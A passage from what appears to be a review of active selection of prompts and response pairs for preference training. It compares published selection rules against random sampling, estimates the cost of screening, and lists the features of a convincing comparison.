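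The number of labels may have favoured random sampling. Each run had 625 steps of 64 pairs. Even if every pair was used four times, that makes 10,000 labelled pairs, as many as there were prompts in the pool. A rule for choosing prompts can make little difference when there are enough labels to cover the whole pool. Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768 labels for a pool of about 25,000 film reviews, and even there the advantage of the reward-difference rule fell from six points at 256 labels to two at 768. On summaries, however, the rule's advantage grew with the number of labels.

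The main results also describe policies at the end of training, so they don't show whether active selection reached the same win rate with fewer labels.

*CoAct* (2026) also ran APL alongside a random baseline, but with a different reward-difference rule. It describes its version as choosing the pairs about which the policy is least certain, whereas Muldrew and colleagues choose the pairs about which it is most certain. Its APL results are therefore not evidence about the original rule.

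### Where random sampling lost

*ActiveDPO* reports that its own rule beat random selection with Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B, on summaries and on long answers to questions. Each round started with 1,000 random prompts and three responses to each, which made 3,000 possible pairs. The rule then chose 50 of these pairs to label, favoring the most uncertain. It measures uncertainty as Das and colleagues' APO does, but uses the gradients of the policy's implicit rewards instead of APO's fixed features.

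In the same experiments, Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well on Gemma but did worse than random selection on Llama 2. The explanation in *ActiveDPO* is that choosing pairs with a large reward difference helps early on, when the policy often ranks pairs wrongly, but that later the policy already ranks most such pairs correctly.

These results are weaker evidence than they look because the same reward model supplied the labels and graded the final policies on 100 prompts per task. *ActiveDPO* notes that selection rules tend to perform more alike on larger models, which fits the results of Oh and colleagues.

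A rule that works for one policy may not work for another. In a separate test, *ActiveDPO* fine-tuned Gemma 2B on two different sets of examples and then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best result for one version and the worst for the other.

Random sampling loses by the widest margin in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of rules for choosing responses. Thirty open models answered each UltraFeedback prompt, and each rule picked two of the 30 responses for a language model to judge. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on the judged pairs, once with DPO and once as a reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points, with the DPO model's gains averaged over tests of mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness and chat.

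| Pair chosen for each prompt | Policy | Reward model, on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that may both be the best (double Thompson sampling) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| A probably good response and a probably bad one (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| The largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |

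Melikidze and colleagues use repeated runs to set the threshold for a significant difference at 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models. By that standard, the two older rules made policies worse than random pairs did. Double Thompson sampling found good responses but often paired two of them, which taught the policy little. Pairing a good response with a bad one worked much better. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones.

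All the rules used the same prompts, so this is evidence that random *pairs* are a poor choice when the responses come from models of very different strength. Melikidze and colleagues leave prompt selection to future work. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, one policy generated all the responses, so there were smaller differences in quality to select on.

### When does screening pay for itself?

Suppose a developer wants to rank 50,000 prompts by reward spread. Generating and scoring five responses per prompt, at an assumed $0.002 per response, costs $500. The same money would buy 500 human labels at $1 each, or 100,000 model labels at $0.005 each.

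If screening costs $C$ and a label costs $p$, a developer who skips it can buy $C/p$ more labels. For $n$ selected labels to be the better purchase, each one must be worth at least

$$1 + \frac{C}{p\,n}$$

random labels. The table gives this value for the assumed prices, leaving out the small cost of generating responses for the random pairs.

| Labels bought after screening | Human labels at $1 | Model labels at $0.005 |
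|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 1.05 | 11 |

With 10,000 human labels, even a rule that makes each label 10% more useful is worth the cost of screening. With 1,000, each selected label has to be worth 1.5 random ones, slightly more than the reward-difference rule achieved on film reviews at 512 labels. With a model as the judge, screening doesn't save money, because two responses and a label for every prompt in the pool would cost $450, less than the screening. The developer might still screen the pool to get a better policy, as in RIP.

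Active selection's 20-fold slowdown added 172 seconds per cycle, which costs about $0.19 if an H200 rents for $4 an hour. If each cycle buys 64 labels at the same label prices, the slowdown adds 0.3% to the cost of human labels and 60% to the cost of model labels. The delay is a bigger problem with human annotators, because they have to finish each batch before the policy can train on it and choose the next.

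Choosing among 30 responses per prompt also looks less efficient once the developer pays for the responses. At the assumed prices, 10,000 selected pairs cost $650 with a model as the judge, and 60,000 random pairs cost $540. With human labels, the selected pairs cost $10,600 and the random pairs cost $60,240. Melikidze and colleagues likewise say they save mainly on annotation rather than on generating responses.

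### What would a convincing test report?

None of these studies settles whether choosing prompts is better than drawing them at random at the same total cost. A test that did would report:

- several training runs for each rule, including any that collapsed
- equal spending on both sides, with the money saved on screening used for more random labels
- results at several label budgets, all well below the size of the pool
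- accuracy on unrelated benchmarks, along with the length of answers and the share that are empty
- verdicts from people or a judge that neither selected the prompts nor labelled the pairs
- the effect of the prompts alone, with the same rule for pairing responses on both sides

Three runs per method are not enough to detect a small gain. If runs of the same method differ by a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a two-point gain could easily be chance. With nine runs each, the number Muldrew and colleagues used, the standard error falls to 0.9 points. Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. If a method collapses one time in ten, there is a 73% chance that none of three runs will collapse.

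Such tests take a lot of compute. *SynAct* (2026), which studies feedback for language-model agents, compared four selection rules while keeping everything else the same. This took one complete training run per rule in each of eight settings, or 32 runs in all, so the comparison covered only two benchmarks. Repeating the comparison three times would have taken 96 runs. Zhao and Jun could do 50 runs because they trained only a linear reward model.
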